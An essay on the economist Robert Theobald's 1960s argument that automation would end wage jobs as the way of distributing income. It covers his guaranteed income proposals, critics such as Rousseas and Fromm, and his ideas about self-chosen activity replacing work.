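# Robert Theobald on work, leisure and meaning after automation

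## 1961–1964: Why Theobald thought jobs could no longer distribute income

Robert Theobald (1929–1999) was a British-American economist. In an industrial country, most people get their income from their own job or a family member's. Theobald argued in the 1960s that computer-controlled machines would soon end the wage job's role as the main way of distributing income. He wanted the government to pay every person an income as a legal right, whether or not they worked, and he expected people freed from wage work to spend their time on activities they chose themselves.

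Theobald came from a British business family in India and studied economics at Cambridge and then Harvard, according to The Seattle Times' *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author* (1999). He left Harvard without finishing, never joined a university, and worked as an independent consultant, lecturer and writer. His friend Stephen Silha recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Robert Theobald* that he preferred the label "radical economist" to "futurist" and kept away from universities to be a "public intellectual". His main books of the 1960s were *The Challenge of Abundance* (1961), *Free Men and Free Markets* (1963), the edited collection *The Guaranteed Income* (1966) and *An Alternative Future for America* (1968).

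### The worry about automation

Many Americans already thought that machines threatened jobs, so Theobald did not have to persuade them. President Kennedy called finding work for men "the major domestic challenge of the Sixties", a remark that the Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) quoted in an essay on automation. The social scientist Donald Michael (1962) gathered the evidence in *Cybernation*, a pamphlet for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a think tank in Santa Barbara, California.

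Michael cited the chemical industry, which had cut its production jobs by 3% since 1956 while its output rose 27%, and the Census Bureau, which needed fifty statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. He also cited the unions' estimate that manufacturing had lost 1.5 million blue-collar jobs in six years. Michael expected machines to replace bank tellers, sales clerks and middle managers too. He warned that the damage would be hard to see, because firms with new machines would mostly stop hiring rather than lay people off, and that the equipment would be in place by the time anyone recognized a national problem. He went through the usual remedies (retraining, shorter hours, public works, moving people to where the jobs were, early retirement), which did not include an income without a job, and did not know whether they would be enough.

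The pamphlet alarmed the American left. Kennedy had recently objected to a 25-hour week for electrical workers. *Cybernation*, an editorial in the socialist quarterly *Dissent*, replied that the real question would soon be "whether industrial workers will have any hours of work", though it conceded that this might be too extreme.

Some people who shared the alarm about automation still expected jobs to survive. In *On the Explosion of Automation*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1964) of the RAND Corporation wrote that hundreds of experts now made their living by "thinking up ways of removing other people from jobs". He thought much white-collar work was paper-shuffling that a computer could do faster and better. Yet he concluded that society could retrain people who lost their jobs, especially for personal services. Theobald needed a further reason to think that displaced workers could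 not find such work.

### Cybernation and the engine block

Theobald found the reason in the difference between automation and cybernation. Michael had coined "cybernation", from Norbert Wiener's "cybernetics", simply to avoid writing "automation and computers" every time. Theobald gave the word a narrower meaning and made it more important to his argument.

In *Cybernation and Human Rights* (1964), an essay for the magazine *Liberation*, Theobald used the making of engine blocks to explain automation. A worker puts a block of metal in at one end of a line of machines, and a finished engine block comes out at the other end without anyone touching it. The line is fast and accurate but can make only engine blocks, and this inflexibility had limited how many people automation could put out of work. Theobald used "cybernation" to mean linking a computer to the automated machinery and letting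 the computer control it. A few people at computers could then run whole systems of machines, and the newest machines, he wrote, could practically repair themselves.

The TransfeRobot, one of Michael's examples, illustrates the flexibility Theobald had in mind. It was a mechanical arm with an electronic controller and interchangeable fingers, and it sold for $2,500. One plant used it to oil clock bearings, another to place typewriter parts, and a car factory to feed pieces of steering assembly into a press.

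Theobald's argument depended on this distinction. If computers were only the latest stage of mechanization, new jobs could be expected to replace the old ones, as they had in the past. Theobald had to show that the past was no guide, and he called the change "something completely new". A critic in The New York Review of Books argued in 1965 that no such break had occurred. The engine block example also raises a difficulty. The socialist writer Michael Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reported that ten men could make as many motor blocks in 1964 as 400 men had made in 1954. Either computers had already reached the engine plants, or the older, inflexible machinery could displace many workers without them.

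### From machines to incomes

Theobald first published the whole argument in 1963. The Nation, a left-liberal weekly, devoted its entire 11 May issue to his nine-chapter essay, which came out later that year as *Free Men and Free Markets* (The Nation, *This Week in 'Nation' History*). His 1964 essay is a shorter version for a radical audience. Their combined argument is roughly as follows.

Theobald thought that machines would soon do all the repetitive tasks of production, mental as well as physical, and that workers needed more and more schooling to compete with them. He thought a high school diploma was already the minimum, at a time when the Department of Labor expected as many as 30% of students to leave school without one.

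Output can keep growing without those workers. Theobald called this abundance, meaning that rich countries could already produce more than their people had the money to buy. He liked to quote U Thant, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who had said of developed countries that "it is no longer resources that limit decisions". If that was so, the United States had no excuse for allowing poverty to continue.

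But people without jobs cannot buy the extra output. Theobald imagined a historian of the next century puzzling over a society in which only people with few unmet needs had money. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists to which he belonged, described how unemployment causes more unemployment. Someone who loses a job falls back on a minimal income and buys little. Firms then do not make the goods that this person would have bought, so other workers lose their jobs and buy less too.

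Theobald concluded that income must stop depending on jobs. He called trying to find a job for everybody "obsolete", and thought retraining and unemployment insurance only patched a system that had lost its basis. He welcomed the change because he expected machines to lift "the curse of Adam", so that people would no longer have to earn their bread by the sweat of their brow.

Most economists of the time would have rejected the third step of his argument. They believed the government could fix a shortage of demand by cutting taxes or spending more, which would lead people to buy more and firms to hire again. On that view, the link between jobs and income didn't need replacing as long as the government set its budget well. Theobald replied that firms would meet the new demand with new machines instead of hiring. Unemployment would therefore rise whatever the government did to promote growth,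 and in 1963 he wrote, "No conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result."

So his conclusion depends on a very strong version of his first step. Machines must take many repetitive jobs and also nearly all the jobs that extra spending would otherwise create, including the teaching, nursing and other personal services that Bellman was counting on. Theobald offered this as a forecast, and his supporting figures were of very mixed quality.

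### The figures in the 1964 essay

| Claim | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate in the 1960s | Around or above 5.5%, falling to 5.1% in the months before the essay | Official statistics |
| Teenage unemployment, 1963 | 17% overall, 27% for Black teenagers | Official statistics |
| People out of work | 3.6 million | Official statistics |
| Part-time workers who wanted full-time jobs, 1962 | Nearly 4% of the labor force | No source |
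| Men aged 14 to 24 who had stopped looking for work | At least 350,000 | Statement by Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor |
| People who wanted jobs | About 8 million | Theobald's estimate |
| Unused productive capacity | $60 billion of goods and services | Theobald's figure, no source |
| Labor force needed for conventional work in future | 10%, or even 2% | Estimates by "some authorities", whom he did not name |

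Theobald had good reason to distrust the official unemployment rate. Statisticians counted people as unemployed only if they had recently looked for a job, so the rate could fall when people gave up looking as well as when they found work. Theobald cited the shrinking share of people in the labor force as evidence that people were giving up.

Theobald never showed how he reached his figure of eight million. In a labor force of about 70 million, the part-time workers who wanted more work numbered roughly 2.8 million. Adding them and Wirtz's young men to the official 3.6 million gives about 6.75 million, which leaves well over a million people for whom Theobald gave no number. He had in mind older workers who called themselves retired, and people in mining and farming districts whose jobs gave them almost nothing to do. Both groups existed, but the largest addition to the official count is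 the part-time workers, who already had jobs. Without them, the numbers he cited total only about four million.

Even if one accepts all eight million, they make up a little over a tenth of the labor force, whereas Theobald predicted that nine-tenths or more of it would become unnecessary. This is the biggest claim in the essay and has the weakest support, because he based it only on the 10% and 2% estimates, with no names or date attached.

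Theobald argued that abundance had arrived because the country could have produced $60 billion more during the previous eight years if people had had the money to buy it. He said capacity was growing by at least $30 billion a year and would be growing by $150 billion a year at the end of the century, estimates he called conservative. The economist Stephen Rousseas wrote in *New Radicalism* (1965) that Theobald had misread the $60 billion figure. Economists call a resource scarce when using it for one thing means giving up another, and a country with full warehouses still faces that choice. Rousseas saw the idle capacity as the ordinary gap between what an economy produces in a slump and what it could produce at full employment.

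Theobald's own allies gave some support to Rousseas. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution estimated that another $40 to $60 billion of output would bring unemployment down to an acceptable level. If so, the unused capacity was roughly the output needed to put people back to work, and could equally be read as a case for more spending. The committee argued that finding enough extra demand would get harder every year, noting that private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. That is a better argument than the $60 billion figure, though jobs that depend on public spending still pay wages.

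### The Triple Revolution memorandum

The committee sent its memorandum to President Johnson on 22 March 1964, with copies to the leaders of Congress and the Secretary of Labor. W. H. Ferry, a vice-president of the body that ran the Santa Barbara center, had started the project and drew heavily on Theobald's ideas. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, Michael Harrington, the student leader Tom Hayden and James Boggs, a Detroit auto worker. The three revolutions in the memorandum were cybernation, nuclear weapons and the worldwide demand for human rights, but most of the text concerned cybernation. Its central demand was that society guarantee every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right".

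The signers tied this demand to the civil rights movement, which had marched on Washington the year before for jobs as well as freedom. The committee argued that Black workers were losing their jobs to machines faster than anyone else, and were asking to enter a system of work and wages that was disappearing for white workers too. "Promises of jobs are a cruel and dangerous hoax," it wrote. Theobald made the same argument in *Liberation* and admitted that a campaign on these terms would lose the movement some of its supporters.

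For the years of transition, however, the committee proposed to create jobs. It wanted 100,000 additional teachers trained each year, up to a million new homes a year, and at least $2 billion a year for public works, which it estimated would employ about 300,000 to 400,000 people. Theobald and Boggs dissented from these proposals in a footnote. They thought that machines rather than people would fill any new openings for conventional work, that people would turn to new forms of "work" and "leisure", and that the proposals suited the old economy of scarcity. Their dissent was consistent with their broader argument, since anyone who believed that public works would keep people employed had less reason to stop relying on jobs to distribute income.

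Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to Johnson, replied to Ferry on 6 April. He listed what the administration was already doing: the war on poverty, a committee on the economic effects of disarmament, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised "thoughtful consideration" of the committee's analysis but did not mention the guaranteed income. Congress set up the commission in August 1964, the month Theobald's essay appeared. A reviewer of the commission's report recalled in The New York Review of Books that by then the economy was booming and unemployment was down to 5%.

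The memorandum gave no amount for an "adequate" income. Theobald's own plan was more specific. It proposed one payment for everybody and a second for middle-income people who lost their jobs.

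## 1963–1965: Basic economic security and committed spending

In *Free Men and Free Markets*, Theobald used the name "basic economic security" for the payment to everybody and "committed spending" for the larger, temporary payment to displaced middle-income people. Committed spending was cash that a household would use for the rent, the mortgage and other bills it had already committed to paying. The name is misleading because it sounds like a public spending program or a kind of work.

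### The floor

Theobald proposed basic economic security for every citizen and anyone who had lived in the United States for five consecutive years. The government would pay it weekly. Peel (1968), in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, a survey for Congress's research service, gives Theobald's first figures as $1,000 a year for each adult and $600 for each child. He later raised them to $1,050 and $650 and wanted them to grow by at least 5% a year, to keep up with prices and productivity. At 5%, they would double in about fourteen years.

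Theobald took his method from the income tax. Each taxpayer had a personal exemption of $600, the amount of income free of tax. He thought the exemption should cover a reasonable standard of living, and that wartime taxes and then inflation had prevented this. He proposed to raise it and to have the government make up the whole difference for anyone whose income fell below it.

Filling the whole gap creates a problem for low-paid workers, since every dollar they earn reduces their payment by a dollar. Theobald therefore added a premium of 10% of a family's private income (from jobs and assets). Peel gives the example of a couple with two children, who are entitled to $3,400 at the later rates. If they earn $2,000, the government pays them $1,400 to reach the entitlement plus a $200 premium, for a total of $3,600. Earning $2,000 makes them $200 better off, equivalent to a 90% tax on their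 wages.

Theobald offered the 10% only as an illustration, and he saw little use in a strong incentive to work if machines were about to take most of the jobs. The taper therefore depends on his forecast. If ordinary jobs survived, a parent of two who earned $3,000 in a year would gain only $300, and many would sensibly stay at home. Peel reports that Theobald came to think some of the rival negative income tax plans achieved the same thing less clumsily. She also describes no rule for ending the premium. Unless it were phased out gradually, a family whose earnings rose just past its entitlement would lose several hundred dollars at once.

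The payment was also small. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market organization, reported that the President's Council of Economic Advisers suggested a 1965 poverty line of $3,000 for a family and $1,500 for a person living alone. At Theobald's original rates, payments to households with no other income would have compared with that line as follows.

| Household | Basic economic security | Poverty line | Difference |
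|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | $1,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |
| Couple | $2,000 | $3,000 | −$1,000 |
| One parent, two children | $2,200 | $3,000 | −$800 |
| Couple, two children | $3,200 | $3,000 | +$200 |

The line was crude because it was the same for families of two and six. Still, the plan would have left single people and childless couples a third below it. The amount for a family of four was near the bottom of the $3,000 to $6,000 that reformers wanted, according to FEE's *Income Without Work* (1966), an attack on the idea by the journalist Henry Hazlitt. Theobald wrote in 1964 of an income on which a person could "live with dignity", but by Peel's account he regarded his own figures as minimum subsistence. He opposed higher amounts until the system was working.

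Theobald expected the floor gradually to replace Social Security, unemployment insurance, public assistance, food stamps and housing subsidies, so at such low rates some people who depended on those programs could have ended up with less. Peel gives the average yearly benefit as $941 for old people on public assistance, $1,012 for disabled people and $1,105 for blind people. Even at Theobald's later rate of $1,050, the average blind recipient would have been $55 worse off.

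### The payment for people who lost good jobs

The rules of committed spending given here come from an essay in The Public i, a community newspaper in Illinois, written decades after the book. According to the essay, people who lost a job would at first receive their average pay from the previous three years. The payment would then shrink by a percentage and stop within four years, when basic economic security would replace it. New social security taxes, other taxes or both would fund the two payments. Theobald also suggested a version for people who chose to leave a job to rest, study, start a business or reconsider their careers.

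Suppose a middle manager with a wife and two children earned $8,000, $9,000 and $10,000 in his last three years at work, and the family has no other income. The salaries are invented for this example. Before tax, the plan would have worked like this.

| Stage | Yearly rate of income | Multiple of the $3,000 poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Last year in the job | $10,000 | 3.3 |
| Committed spending begins | $9,000 | 3.0 |
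| Committed spending has ended, no work | $3,200 | 1.07 |
| Committed spending has ended, part-time job at $2,000 | $3,400 | 1.13 |

With basic economic security alone, the family's income would fall by 68% as soon as the job ended. Committed spending would limit the first fall to 10% and spread the rest over up to four years. The Public i does not give the percentage by which the payment shrank, so the family's income in the years between is unknown. The essay also does not mention a maximum payment, a minimum time in the job, or any rule for someone who found part-time work while receiving the payments.

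The second payment was needed because a family that took on a mortgage when it had $10,000 a year could not pay it out of $3,200. Theobald expected computers to displace middle-income office workers as well as factory workers, which would put many families in this position. Committed spending would give them time to find other work, retrain or move somewhere cheaper. He later devoted a book to the idea, *Committed spending: A Route to Economic Security* (1968).

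Committed spending would have done much less for the people whose prospects worried Theobald most. Payments would have been based on a worker's average pay over three years, and a teenager who had never found a job had no pay to average. Most of the jobless Black teenagers in his figures would have received only the minimum income provided by basic economic security.

### A right that no agency could suspend

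Theobald wanted the Constitution to guarantee the income. In his words, no "governmental agency, judicial body or other organization whatsoever" should be able to suspend or limit a payment. Peel reports that Theobald feared the government might otherwise become tyrannical. If most people had no wage, an official who could stop their payments would have great power over them.

Theobald used the relief system as an example. To qualify in most states, he wrote, workers had to change their whole material situation so drastically that they could seldom return to their former lives. The rules limited what a recipient could own as well as earn. A payment made as a right would not require anyone to become destitute first, or imply that the recipient had failed.

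The absolute wording is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, though. The government would recalculate each family's payment every year from its private income. Someone would have to decide how much a family had earned, or whether an immigrant had lived in the country for five years, and people would dispute those decisions. A court that could not limit payments could not correct one based on a false return. Theobald may have meant only that officials could not attach conditions to the money, which is more workable. A right to an "adequate" income also leaves open who decides what is adequate, and a legislature could weaken the guarantee considerably just by letting prices rise.

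### Why he left markets alone

Theobald thought the guaranteed income would make most economic management unnecessary. Arthur (2016), in a paper on basic income for the Australian Parliamentary Library, explains Theobald's reasoning. As long as people could get an income only through jobs, governments had to keep creating jobs, which they did by manipulating interest rates, taxes and tariffs and by supporting farmers. The result was "a whirling dervish economy dependent on compulsive consumption". Once everyone had a guaranteed income, the government could stop pushing up production, and firms could make whatever people wanted to buy with as few workers as they liked.

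Theobald also had a moral reason, which was that he wanted each person to have as much freedom of choice as the needs of society allowed. He thought that government control of the market would reduce that freedom and would fail in any case. As the title of his book *Free Men and Free Markets* suggests, he meant the income to keep people free, and he separated it from production so that markets would stay free too.

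Theobald would have left prices, output and hiring to the market but regulated the conduct of sellers, in some cases strictly. In the 1964 essay he wanted sellers to refund a multiple of the price when a product did not live up to their claims. He wanted a constitutional amendment requiring every business to serve all customers, to counter racial discrimination. He also wanted penalties for people who distorted information for private gain.

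### Rousseas's reply

The fullest attack on the plan came from the left. In the spring of 1965 *Partisan Review*, a New York literary and political quarterly, opened a debate on whether America had a new radicalism. In his contribution, *New Radicalism*, the critic Nat Hentoff adopted Theobald's guaranteed income and called full employment an "illusory goal". Howe (1965) replied in the summer issue with *The New Radicalism*, which found the movement "more mood than idea". In the same issue Stephen Rousseas, the economist who had objected to Theobald's $60 billion figure, examined *Free Men and Free Markets* to show that Hentoff had relied on the wrong economist.

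Rousseas first disputed the claim of abundance, for which Theobald had cited the country's huge farm surpluses and idle factories. In *New Radicalism*, Rousseas replied that the surpluses existed because every state has two senators, whatever its population, which gives farm states the votes to keep resources in farming. He saw the surpluses as a sign of badly used resources, not of abundance. Theobald's own essay supports Rousseas here. In it Theobald promises "effectively unlimited quantities" of goods, yet a few pages later he calls for "maximum economy in the use of raw materials" if mankind is to survive, and this need to economize is exactly what economists mean by scarcity. But the guaranteed income does not depend on the claim of abundance, because paying each adult $1,000 a year requires enough output and voters willing to be taxed, not unlimited goods.

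More fundamentally, Rousseas argued that there was no need to separate income from jobs if the government could keep everyone employed. He pointed out that most inventions had saved labor, yet real wages had risen about as fast as productivity for sixty-five years, and workers had kept a stable share of output. He thought the government could achieve full employment at any rate of growth, even zero, if it had the will.

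Theobald gave two answers to this view, and they do not fit together well. In 1963 he forecast that growth could not save jobs. According to Peel, he also said that the country could have full employment, but only with inflation, because there were unfilled jobs alongside workers whom nobody would hire at a socially acceptable wage. The second answer is more careful, but it is also a much smaller claim, since it is about a mismatch of skills, which training might reduce, and not the end of jobs.

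Rousseas argued in *New Radicalism* that Theobald's plan would cause inflation. He thought the economy was moving toward services, which machines could not easily take over, so output would grow more slowly than the money people had to spend. Prices would rise, and the poor would "become poor all over again" until the government raised the income floor. The government would also have to raise the middle-class payments, which would push up demand and prices further.

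The risk of inflation depends on where the money comes from. If the government taxed some people to pay others, total demand would rise only to the extent that the recipients spent more of each dollar than the taxpayers would have. The Public i says that Theobald meant to use taxes, which weakens Rousseas's forecast of "chaos". Theobald's later proposal to raise the floor by 5% a year would also have protected the poor from moderate inflation, but if prices were already rising out of control, it would have worsened the spiral Rousseas described. Rousseas had a stronger objection when he complained that the scheme had no mechanism to keep demand in line with supply. Governments restrain demand by raising taxes and interest rates, and Theobald hoped to stop them from using those tools to manage the economy.

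Finally, Rousseas said that the plan would "perpetuate the gap" between the poor and the middle class. He called Theobald an economic conservative and said the proposal had a middle-class bias. Committed spending did pay more to people who had earned more. In the example above, the manager's payments start at $9,000 a year, while a laborer who had averaged $3,000 would start at $3,000, which is less than the floor for a family of four. But if the rules in The Public i are right, both families would receive the same $3,200 after four years, so the plan would preserve the gap for a time and then close it for anyone who stayed out of work. "Conservative" is also a poor description of Theobald, who wanted to force businesses to serve everyone.

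### The charge of a middle-class plot

Theobald had already faced a similar accusation. *Machine Wants Our Jobs, Let's Buy It* (1964), an editorial in Life magazine, reported that an unnamed critic had called the guaranteed income proposed by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution a "sinister plot" by the middle classes to hold the poor down with a handout. Theobald replied, in Life's words, "with tongue only partly in cheek". He said that Barry Goldwater's nomination as the Republican candidate for president pointed to radical change in any case, and that if free incomes for all backed up the senator's talk of truth and freedom, the dignity of the individual would revive in the spirit of Thomas Jefferson.

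The reply was clever because it claimed the right's favorite values for a proposal that Life called an "abrupt leap into socialism", but it did not address the critic's worry that the poor would get a small check and lose their claim to anything better. A floor of $1,000 for a single adult gave some reason for that worry. Theobald gave a better answer in his 1964 essay, where he treated the income as only the first step and also asked for complete education and the best medical care for everyone, whatever their income.

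Life preferred to make workers into owners, so that if machines earned the income, people could live on dividends as their wages fell. The editorial cited a plan by the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler under which a public corporation would guarantee bank loans for buying new stock. Like Theobald, Kelso and Adler wanted people to have an income that did not come from a job, but they wanted it to come from property.

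The Life editorial opened with Charlie Cooper, a 46-year-old London clerk who had won $630,000 in a soccer pool and given up his $29-a-week job. He said he had enjoyed his working life, but "there's no point in doing any more, is there?" It suggested that most people might one day face the same question. Theobald could not answer it with either of his proposed payments, and he turned to what people would do once they no longer needed a wage.

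## 1964–1968: Work as self-chosen activity

Theobald thought people could give up their jobs without giving up work. In the 1964 essay, he distinguished meaningful activity from toil, the repetitive labor people did because they needed the money. He was glad to leave toil to machines. He did not define meaningful activity, but he thought everyone had a right to it, as they did to an income and to the chance to develop fully. Self-chosen activity is a convenient name for what he expected to replace the wage job. It covers study, care, art, community work and production, so long as people take them up without needing the money.

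On this view, Charlie Cooper, the clerk who saw no point in doing any more after his win, had lost only his toil, and his trouble was that he had nothing else to turn to. Theobald thought much of the country was in the same position. He wrote that American society challenged people only to reach economic goals and now denied many of them the chance to do so. He thought a teenager who could not find a job knew of no other way to fulfill himself, and he blamed this for a growing taste for watching violence. He described a crowd in Albany that had urged a disturbed young man to jump to his death and had bet on the outcome. A few news stories are poor evidence of a change in national character, but Theobald's use of them shows that he saw the loss of jobs as a loss of self-respect, which a government check would not repair.

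Theobald expanded this warning in *An Alternative Future for America* (1968), a collection of essays and speeches. A second edition, *An Alternative Future for America II*, followed in 1970. Stephen Silha, who was given the book that year, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor its message that the country was heading for a police state, environmental collapse and economic disparity unless people created a future in which endless material growth was no longer the main goal. In such a future, people would need a reason to work other than contributing to output. The account below of what Theobald thought that reason could be draws on his other essays, letters and speeches, mostly from the same years.

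### A salary for studying

Theobald's main example of meaningful activity was study. He argued in 1964 that a student was "working" at least as relevantly as a man in a factory. He believed that society had so far developed "only a tiny proportion of the potential of most human beings". He therefore proposed a student salary for everyone attending school or university, starting at perhaps age 14 and rising with age. The salary would show young people that society valued them, and by accepting it they would acknowledge an obligation in return.

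Paying students a salary has a practical merit, since some teenagers from poor families leave school to earn money. But it fits oddly with the rest of Theobald's program. He wanted to separate income from jobs through a guaranteed income with no conditions, yet only students who attended school would get the salary. The dropouts he worried so much about would have received nothing extra. If the salary came on top of the guaranteed income, the condition would be mild, because a student could still leave school without going hungry.

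In *Robert Theobald Speaks on Student Power and about this and that*, a speech he gave at the University of Oklahoma in about 1967, Theobald called the university "a sausage machine" for turning out people who could hold jobs. He said that employers wanted good grades, which came from multiple-choice tests, where thinking only got in the way. A student who took on a serious question would probably still be confused at the end of the semester, so he would fail, lose his place and go to Vietnam. Theobald said that universities were training "surrogate computers", people who could reason through a structured problem, although real computers could already do much the same.

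Theobald used the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of learning to explain what was missing from students' education. He argued that students learned to do better within a given situation, as when someone works out how late he can go to lunch and still find food. They did not learn to question the situation itself, which they would need to do to invent a new kind of society. Yet he proposed only a modest change. He wanted students to take three courses a semester instead of five, because he thought new ideas came when the brain had time to play.

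### Why he did not call it leisure

Other writers described the same future as an age of leisure, but leisure usually means the time left over after a job. In *The Challenge of Leisure to the Cult of Work*, an essay from the mid-1960s, Linstromberg observed that Americans valued leisure mostly because it refreshed them for more work. Aristotle, by contrast, thought people worked in order to have leisure, by which he meant using the mind. Linstromberg counted art, the search for knowledge and the upkeep of civilized institutions as leisure in this sense. Theobald's self-chosen activity is closer to Aristotle's leisure than to time off from a job, but Greek leisure belonged to an elite who relied on the work of slaves and laborers, while Theobald wanted it for everybody.

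He also thought that ordinary free time served the job system. In the Oklahoma speech he described a "Consumption Trap" in which, if everyone must have a job, everyone must also buy what those jobs produce. He predicted that, if this went on, high-status people would win the privilege of consuming very little, while those with the lowest status would have to consume an enormous amount. He gave an example in *How is the World Changing?*, a 1974 speech to a conference of volunteers. Americans had agreed during the energy crisis that tourism was not all that vital, he said, but they could not give up much of it without losing too many jobs. If Theobald was right, a shorter working week would not free anyone from the trap, because people would still need jobs and employers would still need them to spend their free time buying things.

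Theobald expected people to do more than rest. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Theobald (1966) addressed the economist Robert Heilbroner, who wanted to put off the guaranteed income to the long run. Theobald wrote that people would "actively re-structure their own lives" rather than wait passively for someone to reorganize society. He expected schools to help once they no longer had to produce "stereotyped units for an industrial-age economy".

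### Income, education and community

In *The Implications of American Physical Abundance* (1968), an article for the Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science, Theobald argued that people could not meet their need for "self-actualization" without economic, educational and community security. Economic security meant having enough resources and knowing that nobody would withdraw them under any circumstances.

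The psychologist Abraham Maslow had popularized that word, which means making full use of one's abilities. In his theory, people mostly turn to it after meeting more basic needs, including food, safety, company and respect. The theory helps to explain why Theobald did not think income was enough. Money can buy food and remove the fear of eviction, but someone who has lost a job may also have lost companions and standing, and may never have learned to do anything else.

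Theobald relied on Maslow for his view of motivation. He told the Oklahoma students that they had to choose between Maslow, who thought people rise to a challenge, and the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, who in Theobald's summary thought people act only in response to rewards and punishments. If Skinner was right, the government should make life on welfare as unpleasant as possible, but if Maslow was right, poverty itself stopped poor people from helping themselves.

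Theobald said that nobody could take both sides of this issue, but he did so in his own proposals. His income plan let people keep a 10% premium on their earnings, and his student salary rewarded attendance. Most people respond both to money and to interest in their work, and the practical question is how much necessary work would still get done if money mattered less.

Theobald turned to community because he needed something other than employers and officials to coordinate what people did. In the 1974 speech he described communities with shared norms, where people make decisions because they care about the result. He thought volunteers could offer a model of such a society, since they already worked together without anyone forcing them, but he scolded them for only filling gaps in a system that did not work. He did not discuss the pressure that a close community can put on its members, who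 might find it harder to refuse their neighbors than a guaranteed income would make it to refuse an employer.

### Who would do the dirty work

In 1964 Theobald's simple answer to who would do unpleasant work was that machines would take over all the toil. Ten years later he was more candid, and told the volunteers that abolishing poverty meant accepting "the end of compulsion". He recalled a perceptive reviewer of his first writing on the guaranteed income, who had seen that he would no longer be able to make anyone work for him. Theobald agreed, and said that poverty was how society got people to do its dirty work.

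As evidence, he said this work became hard to get done whenever the minimum wage rose. That is a poor example, because a higher wage normally makes a job easier to fill. A higher income for people without jobs would have suited his argument better.

An economist would expect the pay for unpleasant jobs to rise until enough people accepted them, or until it became cheaper to build a machine. Customers and taxpayers would then pay more for clean offices and hospitals, which seems fair if the present price depends on workers' fear of hunger. But Theobald's own plan would have made this adjustment very expensive, because low-paid workers would have gained only a tenth of their wages by working. Employers would have had to offer far more than the basic income to find a cleaner.

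Theobald sometimes foresaw the opposite problem. According to the Ripon Society (1969), a group of liberal Republicans, he argued that automation might make work so scarce that people would pay employers to let them work. This is plausible for interesting work, since people already spend money to sail or keep a garden, but much less plausible for unpleasant work such as emptying bedpans. The Ripon Society added that America then had a serious shortage of skilled workers.

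Officials in Washington were discussing a plan for the government to act as "employer of last resort" and find a job for anyone who could not get one elsewhere. Theobald opposed this plan with more certainty than he showed about any solution he favored. In the Oklahoma speech, he predicted that the program would fill up with people who had little education and found it hard to stick at a job. He expected officials to respond by docking a day's pay from anyone fifteen minutes late and forbidding people to change jobs more than once in six months. He called the result "slavery". He offered no example of a program that had gone this way, and his forecast depends on the jobs being compulsory in practice, since people with a guaranteed income could have left.

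Theobald ultimately relied on people to be responsible. He rejected both equal incomes for everyone and a system in which bureaucrats measured out what each person needed, and wanted individuals to choose for themselves what they had to do. In 1974 he answered the objection that human beings were not responsible enough by saying that he could see no other way for humanity to survive. His answer is a reason to hope people will behave responsibly, but not evidence that they will. He could also be far too optimistic about timing. *Teg's 1994*, which he had written with his wife, described a world with no coercive institutions left by 1994, and they included schools, colleges and prisons among those that would have to go.

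### Fromm's condition

Theobald's anthology *The Guaranteed Income* (1966) included a more careful treatment of motivation, *The Psychological Aspects of the Guaranteed Income*, by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. Fromm (1966) argued that two things had always limited human freedom: the violence of rulers and the threat of starvation for anyone who would not work on the terms available. A guaranteed income would remove the threat of starvation, so people could refuse bad jobs or train for better ones, and a woman could leave her husband. Fromm thought people should have the right to live whether or not they were socially useful.

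Fromm considered whether people would work without a financial incentive. He wrote that scientists and artists work for interest, pride or fame, but acknowledged the objection that they are unusually gifted. He therefore pointed to the great effort ordinary people put into unpaid sports and hobbies. He also cited Elton Mayo's study at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric plant in Chicago, where unskilled women produced more once they became interested participants in an experiment on their own work. Fromm concluded that laziness was a symptom of boredom, and that after a month or two of idleness the vast majority of people would beg to work, even unpaid.

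These examples support less than Fromm wanted. The Hawthorne women already had jobs and wages, so their case suggests that interest can make employees work harder, but doesn't show whether they would have come in without pay. Hobbies show that people like to be active, but people choose them for pleasure. Fromm also mentioned the carpenter of medieval Europe, who refused to work more once he had earned enough for his customary standard of living. Fromm meant to show that greed is not natural, but such a carpenter might well stop sooner if the government sent him an income.

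Fromm thought the guaranteed income would solve some economic and social problems but would not make people free unless society also moved from "maximal to optimal consumption". He believed industrial society had produced a type of person he called *homo consumens*, who is anxious and bored. This person tries to fill the emptiness by consuming things such as cigarettes, travel or lectures, and never has enough. Without a change in consumption, people living on the guaranteed income would feel worthless beside those who had more, and people with good salaries would be as afraid as ever of losing them.

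Fromm wanted industry to produce more for public use, such as schools, parks, theaters and hospitals. He also wanted limits on advertising and perhaps a progressive tax on consumption above a threshold. He suggested giving people necessities instead of cash, starting with bread and later adding an annual allowance of one suit, three shirts and six pairs of socks. He expected people to take too much at first and then only what they needed. He admitted that some of these changes were hard to imagine without extensive state intervention, which would have been difficult to combine with Theobald's free markets.

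Theobald mostly agreed with this doubt. He told the Oklahoma students that "too much is worse than enough" and complained that television taught children under five to consume frantically and live in debt. In 1974 he said that a guaranteed income was only the first step and the next was a change of values, from always wanting more to wanting the right amount. Unlike Fromm, who planned what people should consume, he hoped they would tire of excess by themselves as their senses became overloaded and their garbage piled up.

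The ecologist William Vogt was the anthology's pessimist. Kirkus Reviews' *The Guaranteed Income* reported that he feared a further population explosion, a concern about the number of people rather than the meaning of their lives. Theobald's payment for each child gave this fear some basis. On this subject, Theobald said in 1974 that people could either let bureaucrats decide who had children or take the responsibility themselves. He gave the same answer about dirty work.

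### Who had the leisure

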